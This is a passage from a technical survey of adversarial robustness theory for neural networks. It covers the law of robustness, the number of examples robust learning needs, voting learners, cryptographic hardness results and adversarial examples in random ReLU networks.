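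About half of the $n$ examples have that label. Since the examples are independent, the probabilities multiply, and $F$ fits all of them with probability at most roughly

$$e^{-nd/(4cL^2)}.$$

(This drops the factor 2, which matters little when $d$ is much larger than $L^2$.)

The network can choose among many functions after seeing the data. With $N$ functions available, the probability that at least one fits is at most $N$ times the probability for a single function. A fit is therefore unlikely unless $\ln N$ is at least about $nd/(4cL^2)$. If each of the $p$ parameters can take $M$ distinguishable values, then $N=M^p$, and

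$$L\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{4c\,p\ln M}}.$$

Under the theorem's first condition, rounding every parameter to a grid of moderate size changes the outputs only a little, so $\ln M$ stays small.

To analyze approximate fits, Bubeck and Sellke split each label into a predictable part and a noise term $z_i$. They showed that a function's error can be $\varepsilon$ below the noise level only if the average of $F(x_i)z_i$ is at least $\varepsilon/4$. A smooth function is nearly constant on the data, so this average is close to a constant times the average noise, which is close to zero.

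### A smooth fit with about nd parameters

Random points on the unit sphere in high dimension are almost always at least 1 apart, unless there are exponentially many of them. Bubeck and Sellke used this to build a smooth function that fits any labels. In a simple version of their construction, each training input $x_i$ has a cone-shaped bump of radius 1/2 around it:

$$F(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\max\big(0,\,1-2\|x-x_i\|_2\big).$$

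The bumps do not overlap, so $F(x_i)=y_i$ and $L$ is at most 2. The function needs $d$ numbers for each input and one for each label, so it has $n(d+1)$ parameters.

A network with fewer parameters can first project the inputs onto $p/n$ dimensions. This shrinks the distances between them by a factor of about $\sqrt{nd/p}$, so the bumps must be narrower and steeper by the same factor. The resulting Lipschitz constant $L$ matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors for any $p$ between about $n$ and $nd$. For $d=1{,}000$, keeping 100 dimensions cuts the number of parameters by nine-tenths and makes $L$ about three times as large.

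### Large weights, depth and other data

The law can fail if there is no limit on the size of the parameters. A single enormous parameter could index a list of functions that approximates every smooth function to any desired accuracy. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network that violates the law in this way, though it uses a very complicated activation function.

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that a two-layer network with $m$ neurons needs a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt{n/m}$ to fit random labels, whatever its weights. Such a network has about $md$ parameters, so this is the same rate as $\sqrt{nd/p}$. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture for ReLU networks up to a logarithmic factor. Each neuron bends the function along a flat boundary, and bends along different boundaries cannot cancel. If the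 function has Lipschitz constant $L$, its slope can change by at most $2L$ across each boundary, which limits how many distinct functions the network can compute even if its weights are huge. The paper also constructs a ReLU network with $2n$ neurons that fits well-separated data in high dimension with $L$ of constant order.

For a network with $D$ layers, the bound becomes $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$, which is lower for deeper networks of the same size. The factor $D$ nearly disappears if the product of the layers' norms is at most polynomial in $n$ and $d$, and Bubeck and Sellke knew of no network that benefits from this factor. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, doesn't avoid the law either, because the bound for the small network depends only logarithmically on the size of the large one.

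*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) relaxes several other assumptions. The same rate holds for some distributions with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows, and for examples that are successive states of a Markov chain. For a network with several outputs, the lower bound on $L$ falls by at most a factor of the square root of the number of outputs.

### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

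Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with published experiments on adversarially trained MNIST networks, but called the comparison highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, but the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. Replacing $d$ with an effective dimension between 15 and 150 gives $nd$ between about $10^6$ and $10^7$. That range is closer to the experiments than 60,000, the count at one parameter per image.

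ImageNet has about 14 million images with roughly 200,000 numbers each. Bubeck and Sellke assumed that the images' effective dimension was a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000 and estimated that a robust network would need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. Robustly trained ImageNet networks had $10^8$ to $10^9$ at the time, so they raised the possibility that there were no robust ImageNet models simply because the networks were too small.

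That conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension. The range $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ corresponds to an effective dimension between about 700 and 7,000. But Bubeck and Sellke also cite a direct estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, from a study that estimates slightly more than 10 for MNIST. With a dimension of 40, the law requires about $6\times10^8$ parameters, which existing networks already had. Bubeck and Sellke caution that such estimates may not be appropriate, because data on a smaller surface behave as if they had more dimensions.

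All these figures also set the constant in the law to 1, whereas the proven constant is far smaller. Peter's explicit version is

$$L\ge\frac{\varepsilon}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{cQ}},$$

where $Q$ is $p$ times a logarithm, plus a small term. For MNIST with all 784 dimensions, $c=1$ and the largest possible $\varepsilon$, this forces $L$ above 1 only for models with fewer than about 50 parameters. Peter did not optimise the constant, so the true threshold may be much higher. Still, the theorem establishes how the required size grows with $n$ and $d$, and the estimates for particular datasets are extrapolations from that growth.

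### Robustness without nd parameters

If the labels contain no noise, a small model can be both accurate and smooth. In the task with two concentric spheres, for example, the rule that compares an input's length with 1.15 has one parameter and a Lipschitz constant of 1, however many training examples there are.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in widely used datasets are inaccurate or mislabelled. If 3.3% of labels flip at random between 1 and −1, the noise level $\sigma^2$ is $4\times0.033\times0.967$, or about 0.13. Even a perfect fit then has $\varepsilon/\sigma=\sigma\approx0.36$. The parameter count depends on the square of this factor, so the required size falls to about an eighth of $nd$.

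Training can also stop before the network fits the noise, in which case the law doesn't apply. Bubeck and Sellke point out that Rice, Wong and Kolter had already found in experiments that early stopping is useful in adversarial training.

Another limitation is that $L$ measures the function's slope at its steepest point, which may be far from most inputs. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. The bump function does this because it is flat except within 1/2 of a training input, and these regions cover almost none of the sphere. A large $L$ therefore doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists near a typical image.

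Classification versions of the law partly address this by using averages. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves that if a classifier fits its training data with far fewer than about $nd$ parameters, it must have either a large Lipschitz constant or low average confidence. Peter describes a related bound by von Berg and colleagues on the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. For a classifier chosen from $e^p$ possibilities, with $p\ge n$, this distance is at most of order $p/(n\sqrt d)$.

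A network with enough parameters to be robust may still learn a fragile function. Bombari and colleagues studied random-feature models, in which the first layer keeps its random starting values and only the last layer learns. In their setting, these models remain sensitive to small changes in the input at every size, while another type of model becomes robust once $p$ exceeds about $nd$.

### Data without isoperimetry

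Wu and colleagues dropped the isoperimetry condition and allowed any inputs in a ball of radius 1. For models with $p$ parameters of moderate size, they proved that

$$L\ \gtrsim\ \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac np}.$$

The factor $\sqrt d$ is missing because a smooth function can vary by order $L$ on arbitrary inputs in the ball, whereas its typical variation under isoperimetry is of order $L/\sqrt d$.

One paper proves a weaker lower bound and suggests that about $n$ parameters may therefore be enough for a smooth fit. But a weaker lower bound can't establish this for any particular dataset, and uniform data on a high-dimensional sphere still requires about $nd$ parameters. The paper's argument that its bound is tight also relies on an earlier result for two-layer networks, which it treats as $\sqrt{n/p}$ even though that result counts neurons, not parameters.

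The bound is nevertheless nearly tight for some data. If the inputs lie on a sphere in a known subspace whose dimension is a modest multiple of $\ln n$, random points there are still about 1 apart, and the bump function needs only about $n\ln n$ parameters. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which a network with a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, but these do not distinguish between the two laws either. That is 20 parameters per image, which the original law would also permit if the effective dimension were about 20.

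Their second theorem, which holds for models of any size, gives $L\gtrsim\varepsilon n^{1/d}$. The bound grows with $n$ because more points in a ball of fixed size must lie closer together, and fitting noisy labels on nearby points requires a steep function. They conclude that too much data can harm robustness, and suggest using fewer examples or adding artificial input dimensions. The bound gives little support for this advice in practice. With its explicit constants, it implies $L>1$ only when $n^{1/d}$ exceeds 768, which for $d=15$ means more than $10^{43}$ examples. It also concerns only the fit to training data, whereas extra images substantially raised robust accuracy on new images in the self-training experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues.

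### Robustness on new inputs

The bump function withstands any change shorter than 1/2 on every training input, but it is useless for prediction. A new random point on the sphere is almost always too far from the training inputs to fall inside a bump, so the output there is 0. Robustness on training data and robustness on new data may therefore require very different network sizes.

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a ReLU network with about $nd$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can classify all $n$ training examples correctly under every allowed change if the radius is less than a quarter of the distance between the classes. It also proves that some datasets require at least about $\sqrt{nd}$ parameters.

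Robust classification of new data can require exponentially many parameters in $d$, even when a flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly. In one family of such tasks, each of the first $d-1$ coordinates takes one of $K$ equally spaced values, which gives a grid of $K^{d-1}$ points. Each grid point has an arbitrary label, and its last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one class and slightly below for the other. Without an adversary, the last coordinate is enough to classify every point correctly.

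An adversary can erase this clue by moving the last coordinate to 1/2. A robust classifier must therefore determine the label of each grid point from its position alone. Since the labels were arbitrary, the network family must be able to produce nearly every labelling of the grid. The VC dimension of a family is the size of the largest set of points it can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks it grows only polynomially with $p$, so the number of parameters must grow exponentially with $d$, even if the classifier may mislabel a small constant share of the points.

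With $K=5$ and $d=784$, the grid has about $10^{547}$ points. The theorem shows that some labelling of them is hard, and a labelling with no pattern would also be impossible to learn from any feasible number of examples. Photographs have patterns that let networks classify new images well, so the construction is weak evidence of how large a network for photographs must be.

Li and colleagues obtained better results for data on a surface with $k$ dimensions, where the required size is exponential in roughly $k$ instead of $d$. They also proved a lower bound of order

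$$\Big(s\sqrt{d/k}\Big)^{-k/2},$$

where $s$ is the ℓ∞ distance between the classes. This is large only if $s$ is smaller than $\sqrt{k/d}$. For MNIST, with $k$ about 10, the threshold is 0.11, but Yang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.737 between the classes. The formula then gives a value below 1 and so requires nothing of the network. Li and colleagues conjecture that limited network size explains the drop in robust accuracy from training to test images, but their theorems do not establish this for real datasets.

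Bubeck and Sellke had left open how a smooth fit to the training data relates to robust error on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, address this with a short argument about squared error. If a function's training error is at most $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$, an adversary with radius $r$ can raise it to at most $(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}+Lr)^2$. The expected error on new data is at least $\sigma^2$ even without an adversary. The gap between robust error on new data and on the training data is therefore at least

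$$\sigma^2-\Big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}+Lr\Big)^2.$$

With $\sigma^2=0.25$, $\varepsilon=0.09$ and $L=1$, the guaranteed gap is 0.09 at $r=0$, 0.0475 at $r=0.05$ and zero at $r=0.1$. The bound is thus largest when there is no adversary, and it detects ordinary memorisation of noise.

More and colleagues also derive a lower bound on $L$ that depends on the radius. As $n$ grows, this bound levels off at $(\sigma-\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon})/r$, which is 2 in the example at $r=0.05$. Wu and colleagues' bound applies to the same functions but keeps growing with $n$, so it is stronger for large enough $n$. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters, and More and colleagues give no upper limit on the robust error of a smooth network. No one has proved that a network with about $nd$ parameters and a smooth fit to its training data will also be robust on new data.

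## How many examples and how much computation robust learning needs

Even when a network is large enough to be robust, training still has to find a robust classifier with limited examples and computing time. The sample complexity of a task is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given error.

### The Gaussian model

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares ordinary and robust learning on two Gaussian clouds. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is $y\theta$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of its $d$ coordinates. The learner does not know the centre $\theta$, which has length $\sqrt d$. If $\sigma$ is at most a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, one example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result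 as the weight vector $w$ of a linear classifier.

Each weight is then a very noisy estimate of the corresponding coordinate of $\theta$. This hardly affects ordinary classification, because the noise in $w$ is independent of the noise in a new input and mostly cancels in the sum $w\cdot x$. But an ℓ∞ adversary can shift a linear score by $r\|w\|_1$, where the noise does not cancel because the norm adds the absolute values of the weights.

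Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise in the weights by $\sqrt n$. The table shows the result for $d=1{,}000{,}000$, $\sigma=20$ and $r=0.25$, when every coordinate of $\theta$ is 1 or −1.

| Examples | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | nearly 100% |
| 16 | nearly 0 | 57% |
| 25 | nearly 0 | 1.6% |
| 100 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |

With one training example, a correct score averages 1 million and the adversary can lower it by 4 million; with 25 examples, that reduction falls to 0.82 million. While the noise dominates the weights, $\|w\|_1$ is about $0.8\,d\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the adversary can lower the score by more than its average until $n$ reaches about $0.64\,r^2\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ grows like $d^{1/4}$, this threshold grows like $r^2\sqrt d$.

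Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning algorithm does much better. With fewer than about $r^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, the expected robust error of any algorithm is close to 1/2. In the proof, they draw $\theta$ at random from a standard Gaussian. Given the training data, a new input with label 1 then has a Gaussian distribution around some point $\bar z$, and a new input with label −1 has the same distribution around $-\bar z$. With few examples, $\bar z$ is close to zero. If none of its coordinates exceeds $r$ in absolute value, the adversary can subtract $\bar z$ from the inputs of the first class and add it to those of the second. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than random guessing, however it was trained.

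The logarithm matters at realistic sizes. For $d=1{,}000{,}000$, $\sigma=20$ and $r=0.25$, the exact form of the bound guarantees a robust error of at least about 29% with one example, but almost no error with two. The bound therefore leaves open whether a better method than averaging could succeed with far fewer than 25 examples.

### Data that are easier to learn robustly

How many more examples robust learning needs than ordinary learning depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, where each coordinate agrees with a hidden pattern for the class with probability $1/2+\tau$. One example is again enough for ordinary learning if $\tau$ is at least a constant times $d^{-1/4}$. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, and none withstands ℓ∞ changes larger than $3\tau$. But rounding every coordinate to 1 or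 −1 before classifying undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust learning too.

MNIST digits resemble this second model, since nearly all their pixels are black or white. When Schmidt's team put a fixed rounding layer at the front of their MNIST networks, the networks needed significantly fewer examples to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

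The team also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The networks needed many more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy without one. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, accuracy without an attack levelled off well before accuracy under attack did. These results fit the theory, but the Gaussian lower bound covers every algorithm, while the experiments used only one training method on a few convolutional networks, so another method might need fewer images.

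### Guarantees for every distribution

Another approach is to find how many examples are enough for any data distribution. The learner chooses a class of classifiers in advance, such as all linear ones. With high probability over the training examples, the classifier it outputs must have a robust error at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the best classifier in the class. This is the robust version of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

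The number of examples that ordinary learning needs depends on $v$, the VC dimension of the class. About $v/\varepsilon$ examples are enough if some classifier in the class makes no errors, and about $v/\varepsilon^2$ otherwise. In the first case, a learner that picks any classifier in the class that fits the training data needs at most a logarithmic factor more than $v/\varepsilon$. This is proper learning, because the output belongs to the class. An improper learner may output something else, such as a majority vote of several classifiers.

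In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved that proper learning can fail completely when the learner has to be robust. A version of their construction for 100 training examples uses 300 inputs so far apart that an adversary can never turn two of them into the same point. For every choice of 100 of these inputs, the class contains one classifier that labels a single exceptional point near each of them "no" and every other point "yes". No two classifiers share an exceptional point. The VC dimension is 1, because labelling two points in all four ways would require two classifiers that both label the same point "no".

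Now suppose that only 200 of the inputs occur, equally often and always with the label "yes". One classifier in the class has its exceptional points near the other 100 inputs, so its robust error is zero. But 100 training examples include at most 100 of the 200 inputs. Whichever classifier a proper learner picks, on average at least 50 of its 100 exceptional points lie near inputs that occur, so its average robust error is at least 25%. Labeling every input "yes" would give zero robust error, but the class doesn't contain that rule. Montasser and colleagues combined such constructions for every sample size into one class, still of VC dimension 1, that no proper learner can learn robustly from any fixed number of examples.

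They also proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension. When the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, their learner needs about $vv^*/\varepsilon$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Here $v^*$ is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers for which every combination of "yes" and "no" answers occurs at some input. For linear classifiers it is of the same order as $v$, but for some classes it is $2^{v+1}-1$, or about two million when $v=20$.

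### Voting removes the extra cost

Two papers from 2026 removed the factor $v^*$ from the number of examples needed. In August, Montasser (2026) proved in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that about $v/\varepsilon$ examples are enough when the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) independently proved the same result in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. They also proved that about $v/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough whether or not the class contains such a classifier. Montasser's bound for this general case has extra logarithmic factors.

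In the worst case over distributions, these numbers match those for ordinary learning up to constants. They cannot be much smaller, because robust learning becomes ordinary learning when the adversary is allowed no changes.

Both methods train many classifiers on random parts of the data and take a vote. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, each part includes each training example with probability 1/2. A robust minimiser then searches the class for a classifier that makes the fewest robust errors on that part. The learner labels a new input with the majority answer of these classifiers. Montasser draws the examples in each part with replacement, so the same example can occur several times.

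A vote helps because the adversary needs a single change that fools at least half of the classifiers. Each classifier may have an error near almost every input, as in the construction with exceptional points, but the errors can lie in different places. In that construction, the vote is wrong at a point only if at least half of the parts produced the same classifier.

### The counting proof

The proof is short when the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. Given $n$ examples, we leave out each one in turn and train a vote on the other $n-1$. Let $q$ be the number of examples on which an adversary can fool the vote trained without that example. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that $q$ is at most $60v$ for every $n$. Since a new example is statistically no different from one left out, the expected robust error of a vote trained on $n-1$ examples is at most $60v/n$.

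For each of these $q$ examples, we fix one allowed change that fools the vote and call the changed input $z_i$. We then consider the classifiers trained on all $2^n$ subsets of the data.

1. Half of the subsets omit example $i$, and these are exactly the ones that vote when it is left out. Because the vote is wrong at $z_i$, at least half of their classifiers are wrong there, which is a quarter of all $2^n$. A classifier from a random subset is therefore wrong on at least $q/4$ of the points $z_i$ on average. It follows that at least one subset in 16 produces a classifier that is wrong on $q/5$ or more of them.

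2. A class of VC dimension $v$ can produce only a limited number of error patterns on $q$ points, at most $(eq/v)^v$ when $q$ is at least $v$. Some pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from at least $2^n/\big(16(eq/v)^v\big)$ subsets.

3. A classifier trained on a subset that contains example $i$ withstands every allowed change to it, so it is right at $z_i$. All subsets that produce the pattern must then omit the same $q/5$ or more examples. At most $2^{n-q/5}$ subsets do so.

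Comparing the last two counts gives

$$2^{q/5}\le16\,\Big(\frac{eq}{v}\Big)^v.$$

The left side grows exponentially with $q$ and the right side only polynomially, so $q$ cannot be large. For $v=1$ and $q=60$, the left side is 4,096 and the right side about 2,610, which violates the inequality.

This bounds the expected error. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri repeat the vote on the first $t$ examples for every $t$ from about $n/4$ to $n-1$, then take a vote among the resulting classifiers. When no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, the learner keeps the share of "yes" votes and uses separate data to choose how large that share must be for it to answer "yes".

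### Why the Gaussian gap remains

The voting theorems compare the hardest distribution for robust learning with the hardest one for ordinary learning, and the two may differ. Linear classifiers on $d$ inputs have a VC dimension of about $d$, so even ordinary learning takes on the order of $d$ examples for some distributions. In the million-dimensional example with Gaussian clouds, ordinary learning takes one example and robust learning by averaging takes about 25, whereas the worst case is on the order of a million.

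Robustness can therefore multiply the number of examples needed for a particular distribution without pushing it above the worst-case bound. Photographs are also a particular distribution, so the theorems do not determine how much extra data robustness requires for them. The gains Raghunathan and colleagues made with extra images suggest that, at least for adversarial training, CIFAR-10 requires a lot.

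The constants also matter. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training examples, $60v/n$ is below 1 only if $v$ is below about 830, but even linear classifiers on 3,072 pixel values have a VC dimension of 3,073. Hanneke and Shaeiri did not try to make the constant small. VC bounds for ordinary learning are similarly uninformative about large networks, which often do well with far fewer examples than the bounds require.

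### What the voting method needs

An exact vote over all subsets is impossible in practice, since 50,000 examples have about $10^{15{,}051}$ subsets, but a random sample of them is enough. Montasser's method then needs about $v^*$ classifiers, plus a term for the desired confidence, and computers can train them in parallel. The 2019 learner could need on the order of $n^v$ classifiers, and its boosting procedure processed them in sequence.

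The number of examples thus no longer depends on the dual dimension, but the number of classifiers still does, whereas in ordinary learning a vote of three classifiers is enough. Montasser proved that methods that learn about the class only by calling a robust minimiser cannot avoid this dependence. For every $v$, there are classes on which any such method with fewer than $2^{v+1}-1$ calls (2,047 for $v=10$) has a robust error above 20% at least a third of the time, however many examples it has.

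The robust minimiser is a more serious obstacle. Step 3 of the proof requires each classifier to withstand every allowed change to its training examples. Adversarial training checks only the changes that its attack finds, and confirming that a network withstands all the others is NP-hard in general. Hanneke and Shaeiri report no experiments, but they suggest trying the vote with adversarially trained networks anyway, perhaps as a remedy for robust overfitting, in which further training lowers robust accuracy on new images.

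The learner must also know which changes the adversary may make. The theorem holds for any set of allowed changes, including sets that no norm describes, but it does not guarantee that a vote trained against ℓ∞ changes will withstand rotations.

Finally, the output is usually a vote among several classifiers, so every prediction means running all of them. For some classes, given any collection of classifiers, some member of the class gives the majority's answer wherever fewer than a share $1/k$ of the collection disagrees. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that this one classifier can then replace the vote, but this requires about $k\log k$ times as many examples.

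### A robust classifier that is hard to find

Having enough examples may not help if computing a classifier from them takes too long. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) used cryptography to construct a task with this problem in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. Degwekar and colleagues gave a version that is easier to follow and needs a weaker assumption.

It uses a pseudorandom function $F_k$, which turns a string $x$ into a single bit with the help of a secret key $k$. Anyone with the key can compute the bit quickly, but no fast algorithm can tell the function's outputs from coin tosses without it. Such functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist. The other ingredient is an error-correcting code $C$, which adds redundancy to a message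 so that a decoder can recover it after some bits have flipped. The simplest code repeats every bit several times, though much more efficient ones exist.

Let $x$ be a random string of 127 bits and $k$ a fixed key of 128 bits. Inputs of the two classes have the form

$$\big(0,\;C(x,F_k(x))\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\big(1,\;C(x,1-F_k(x))\big).$$

Ordinary classification is trivial because the first bit is the label. A fast robust classifier also exists. It ignores the first bit, decodes the rest to recover $x$ and the bit next to it, and uses the key to check whether that bit equals $F_k(x)$. With a suitable code, the classifier works even if an adversary flips an eighth of the encoded bits.

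An adversary can remove the easy clue by always setting the first bit to 0, which changes at most one bit of the input. The learner, which does not have the key, then has to predict $F_k(x)$ for a string it has almost certainly never seen. Any fast learner that did this noticeably better than random guessing would break the pseudorandom function.

A learner with unlimited time could identify the key from a few hundred examples, because each one rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys. The obstacle is computation, since the learner would have to search through about $3\times10^{38}$ keys. Replacing $F_k$ in the same construction with a function that nobody can compute quickly gives a task for which no fast robust classifier exists.

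Bubeck and colleagues used strings from a pseudorandom generator built on the product of two secret primes. The classifier has to tell these strings from truly random ones, which is easy for someone who knows the primes. They stated that a fast classifier can withstand changes comparable in size to the inputs. Degwekar and colleagues point out that the primes can be used to identify only unaltered strings, so the classifier has to undo the adversary's changes by trial and error. A 1,000-bit string has about 500,000 possible pairs of flipped bits but $2.6\times10^{23}$ possible sets of ten, so the fast classifier is robust only to a small, fixed number of flips. An error-correcting code fixes this problem.

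The adversary arguably contributes little in these tasks, because the underlying problem was already hard and the first bit merely gave away the answer. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge this about their first construction and offer another. One class consists of the codewords of a random linear code, and the other consists of the same codewords with every bit flipped. A learner can use linear algebra to work out the code from unaltered examples, and can even generate new examples of both classes. Once an adversary flips some bits at random, telling the classes apart becomes a version of learning parity with noise, a problem cryptographers believe is hard. Whoever created the code can keep a hidden shortcut that still allows fast classification, but only if the number of flips is at most proportional to the square root of the input's length.

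### Hardness that works against the adversary

Adversaries also have limited computing time. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs tasks on which a classifier withstands every fast attack even though adversarial examples exist. The construction starts from any classifier that is accurate but vulnerable to changes in a limited number of bits, and attaches a digital signature to each input. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature quickly, but anyone with the public key can check it. The new classifier rejects inputs with invalid signatures and passes the rest to the original classifier.

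An adversary who alters the input now needs a new signature to match. The signature is short enough to replace within the allowed number of changes, but only an adversary with unlimited time can find a valid one, by trying all possibilities.

The learner should need only ordinary examples, so in the full construction every input comes with its own public key. An adversary could then generate a new key pair and sign the altered input with it. Garg and colleagues therefore store the public key in an error-correcting code, so that replacing it would take more changes than the adversary is allowed. They also construct a task in which the classifier must always answer. The robust error on this task is almost zero against fast adversaries and about 1/2 against adversaries with unlimited computation.

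This protection requires signed inputs, and photographs normally have no signature. The signature only reveals that someone has altered the input, so the original classifier is as fragile as before. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness could protect image classifiers. Fast gradient attacks already reduce the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-10 to zero, which gives little reason to expect that it could. Hardness also fails to help on some artificial tasks. Garg and colleagues cite a proof by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody that, when an input's coordinates are independent, a fast adversary can find harmful changes to a small share of them.

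### Whether image classification is hard in this sense

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse to their constructions. If a task has a fast robust classifier that no fast learner can find, then one-way functions exist and can be built from the task. Under some further conditions, the task also gives a weak form of public-key cryptography. They would be very surprised if image classification yielded cryptography. Their optimistic reading is that when a natural task has a robust classifier, a fast learner can find it, but researchers have not yet discovered the right algorithm.

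Their converse counts a task as hard only if a single fast adversary can reduce every fast learner to guessing. Image classification could be hard in a milder way from which no cryptography would follow, for example if each network needed its own attack, or if fast learners could reach 75% robust accuracy but not 90%.

CIFAR-10 does not meet the demanding definition at the usual ℓ∞ radius. The small network on RobustBench, which was trained by gradient descent, has a certified accuracy of 32.24%, provably better than the 10% expected from guessing. The cryptographic constructions therefore do not describe this task, and they cannot be used to estimate how much higher a fast learner could go.

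## What gradient descent and adversarial training find

Even where a fast learning algorithm could find a robust classifier, gradient descent may produce a fragile one. It starts from random weights, and networks with random weights are already fragile.

### Networks with random weights

Take a network with one hidden layer of $N$ neurons and a single output whose sign is the answer:

$$F(x)=\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_{j=1}^N a_j\,\varphi(w_j\cdot x).$$

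Each $a_j$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, each coordinate of $w_j$ is Gaussian with variance $1/d$, and the input has length $\sqrt d$, so every product $w_j\cdot x$ is a standard Gaussian. With ReLU neurons, $F(x)$ has variance 1/2, so its typical size is about 0.7. The gradient is the sum of the active neurons' weight vectors, with random signs, divided by $\sqrt N$. There are about $N/2$ of these vectors, each of length 1, so the gradient's length is also about 0.7.

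If $F$ were linear near $x$, the distance to the nearest sign change would be $|F(x)|/\|\nabla F(x)\|$, which is typically around 1. An input with CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates has length 55 on this scale, so the distance is less than 2% of the input's length. For an input of any length with $d$ coordinates, the distance is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$.

The output is small compared with the gradient because the gradient points in a nearly random direction. A ReLU network without biases satisfies $F(x)=\nabla F(x)\cdot x$. If the gradient and $x$ pointed the same way, the output would be about 39 in this example, but in high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to $x$. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) points out that random linear functions have the same weakness.

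The gradient also has to stay nearly constant along the path. It changes whenever a neuron switches on or off, but moving the input by 1 rotates the input vector by an angle of only about $1/\sqrt d$. A fixed move of this length switches a fraction $1/(\pi\sqrt d)$ of the neurons, or about 0.6% for $d=3{,}072$, so the path can cross many linear pieces while the gradient hardly changes. In this form, the linearity explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues is compatible with the later finding that an input and its fast-gradient counterpart lie on different pieces.

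An attacker chooses the direction after seeing the weights, so a proof has to cover all directions at once. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that one gradient step of constant length flips the network's answer with high probability. Their proof allows any number of neurons from a constant to nearly exponential in $d$ for smooth activation functions, but needs somewhat more than $d$ neurons for ReLU. They also note that for ReLU, moving along the sum of the vectors $a_jw_j$ works for every input.

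The first result of this kind, *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020), used a different argument. It applies to networks of constant depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. The gradient is a product of the weight matrices, with the columns of inactive neurons set to zero. Daniely and Schacham showed that the gradient's length stays above a constant as long as a fixed share of the neurons in each layer remains active, which holds everywhere within a distance of order $\sqrt{\log d}$ of the input. An attacker who follows the gradient that far changes the output by more than its starting value, even if the gradient changes direction along the way.

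Bartlett and colleagues removed the condition that layers must shrink. Their theorem covers any fixed depth if the narrowest layer is wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest. But the constant in the distance grows exponentially with depth. The result fails for very deep random networks. Their output is almost the same for every input, so they have no adversarial examples but are useless as classifiers.

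None of these proofs covers trained networks, because training changes the weights. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on trained networks with two to eight layers that told odd MNIST digits from even ones. They scaled the images to length 28, which makes $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ equal to 1. Gradient descent found adversarial examples at a distance of a few units for most of the 1,000 images they tried.

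### Large margins with short distances

To study trained networks, theorists usually replace gradient descent by gradient flow, its limit for infinitely small steps. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, showed where gradient flow ends for a class of networks that includes two-layer ReLU networks. Let $\theta$ stand for all weights and biases together, and let the labels be 1 and −1. With a logistic or exponential loss, once the average loss falls below $1/n$, the weights grow forever, and their direction approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for

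$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_iF(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the counterpart of a zero gradient for constrained problems. A KKT point need not be the true minimum. Only the direction of $\theta$ matters for robustness, because scaling all weights and biases by the same factor leaves every answer unchanged.

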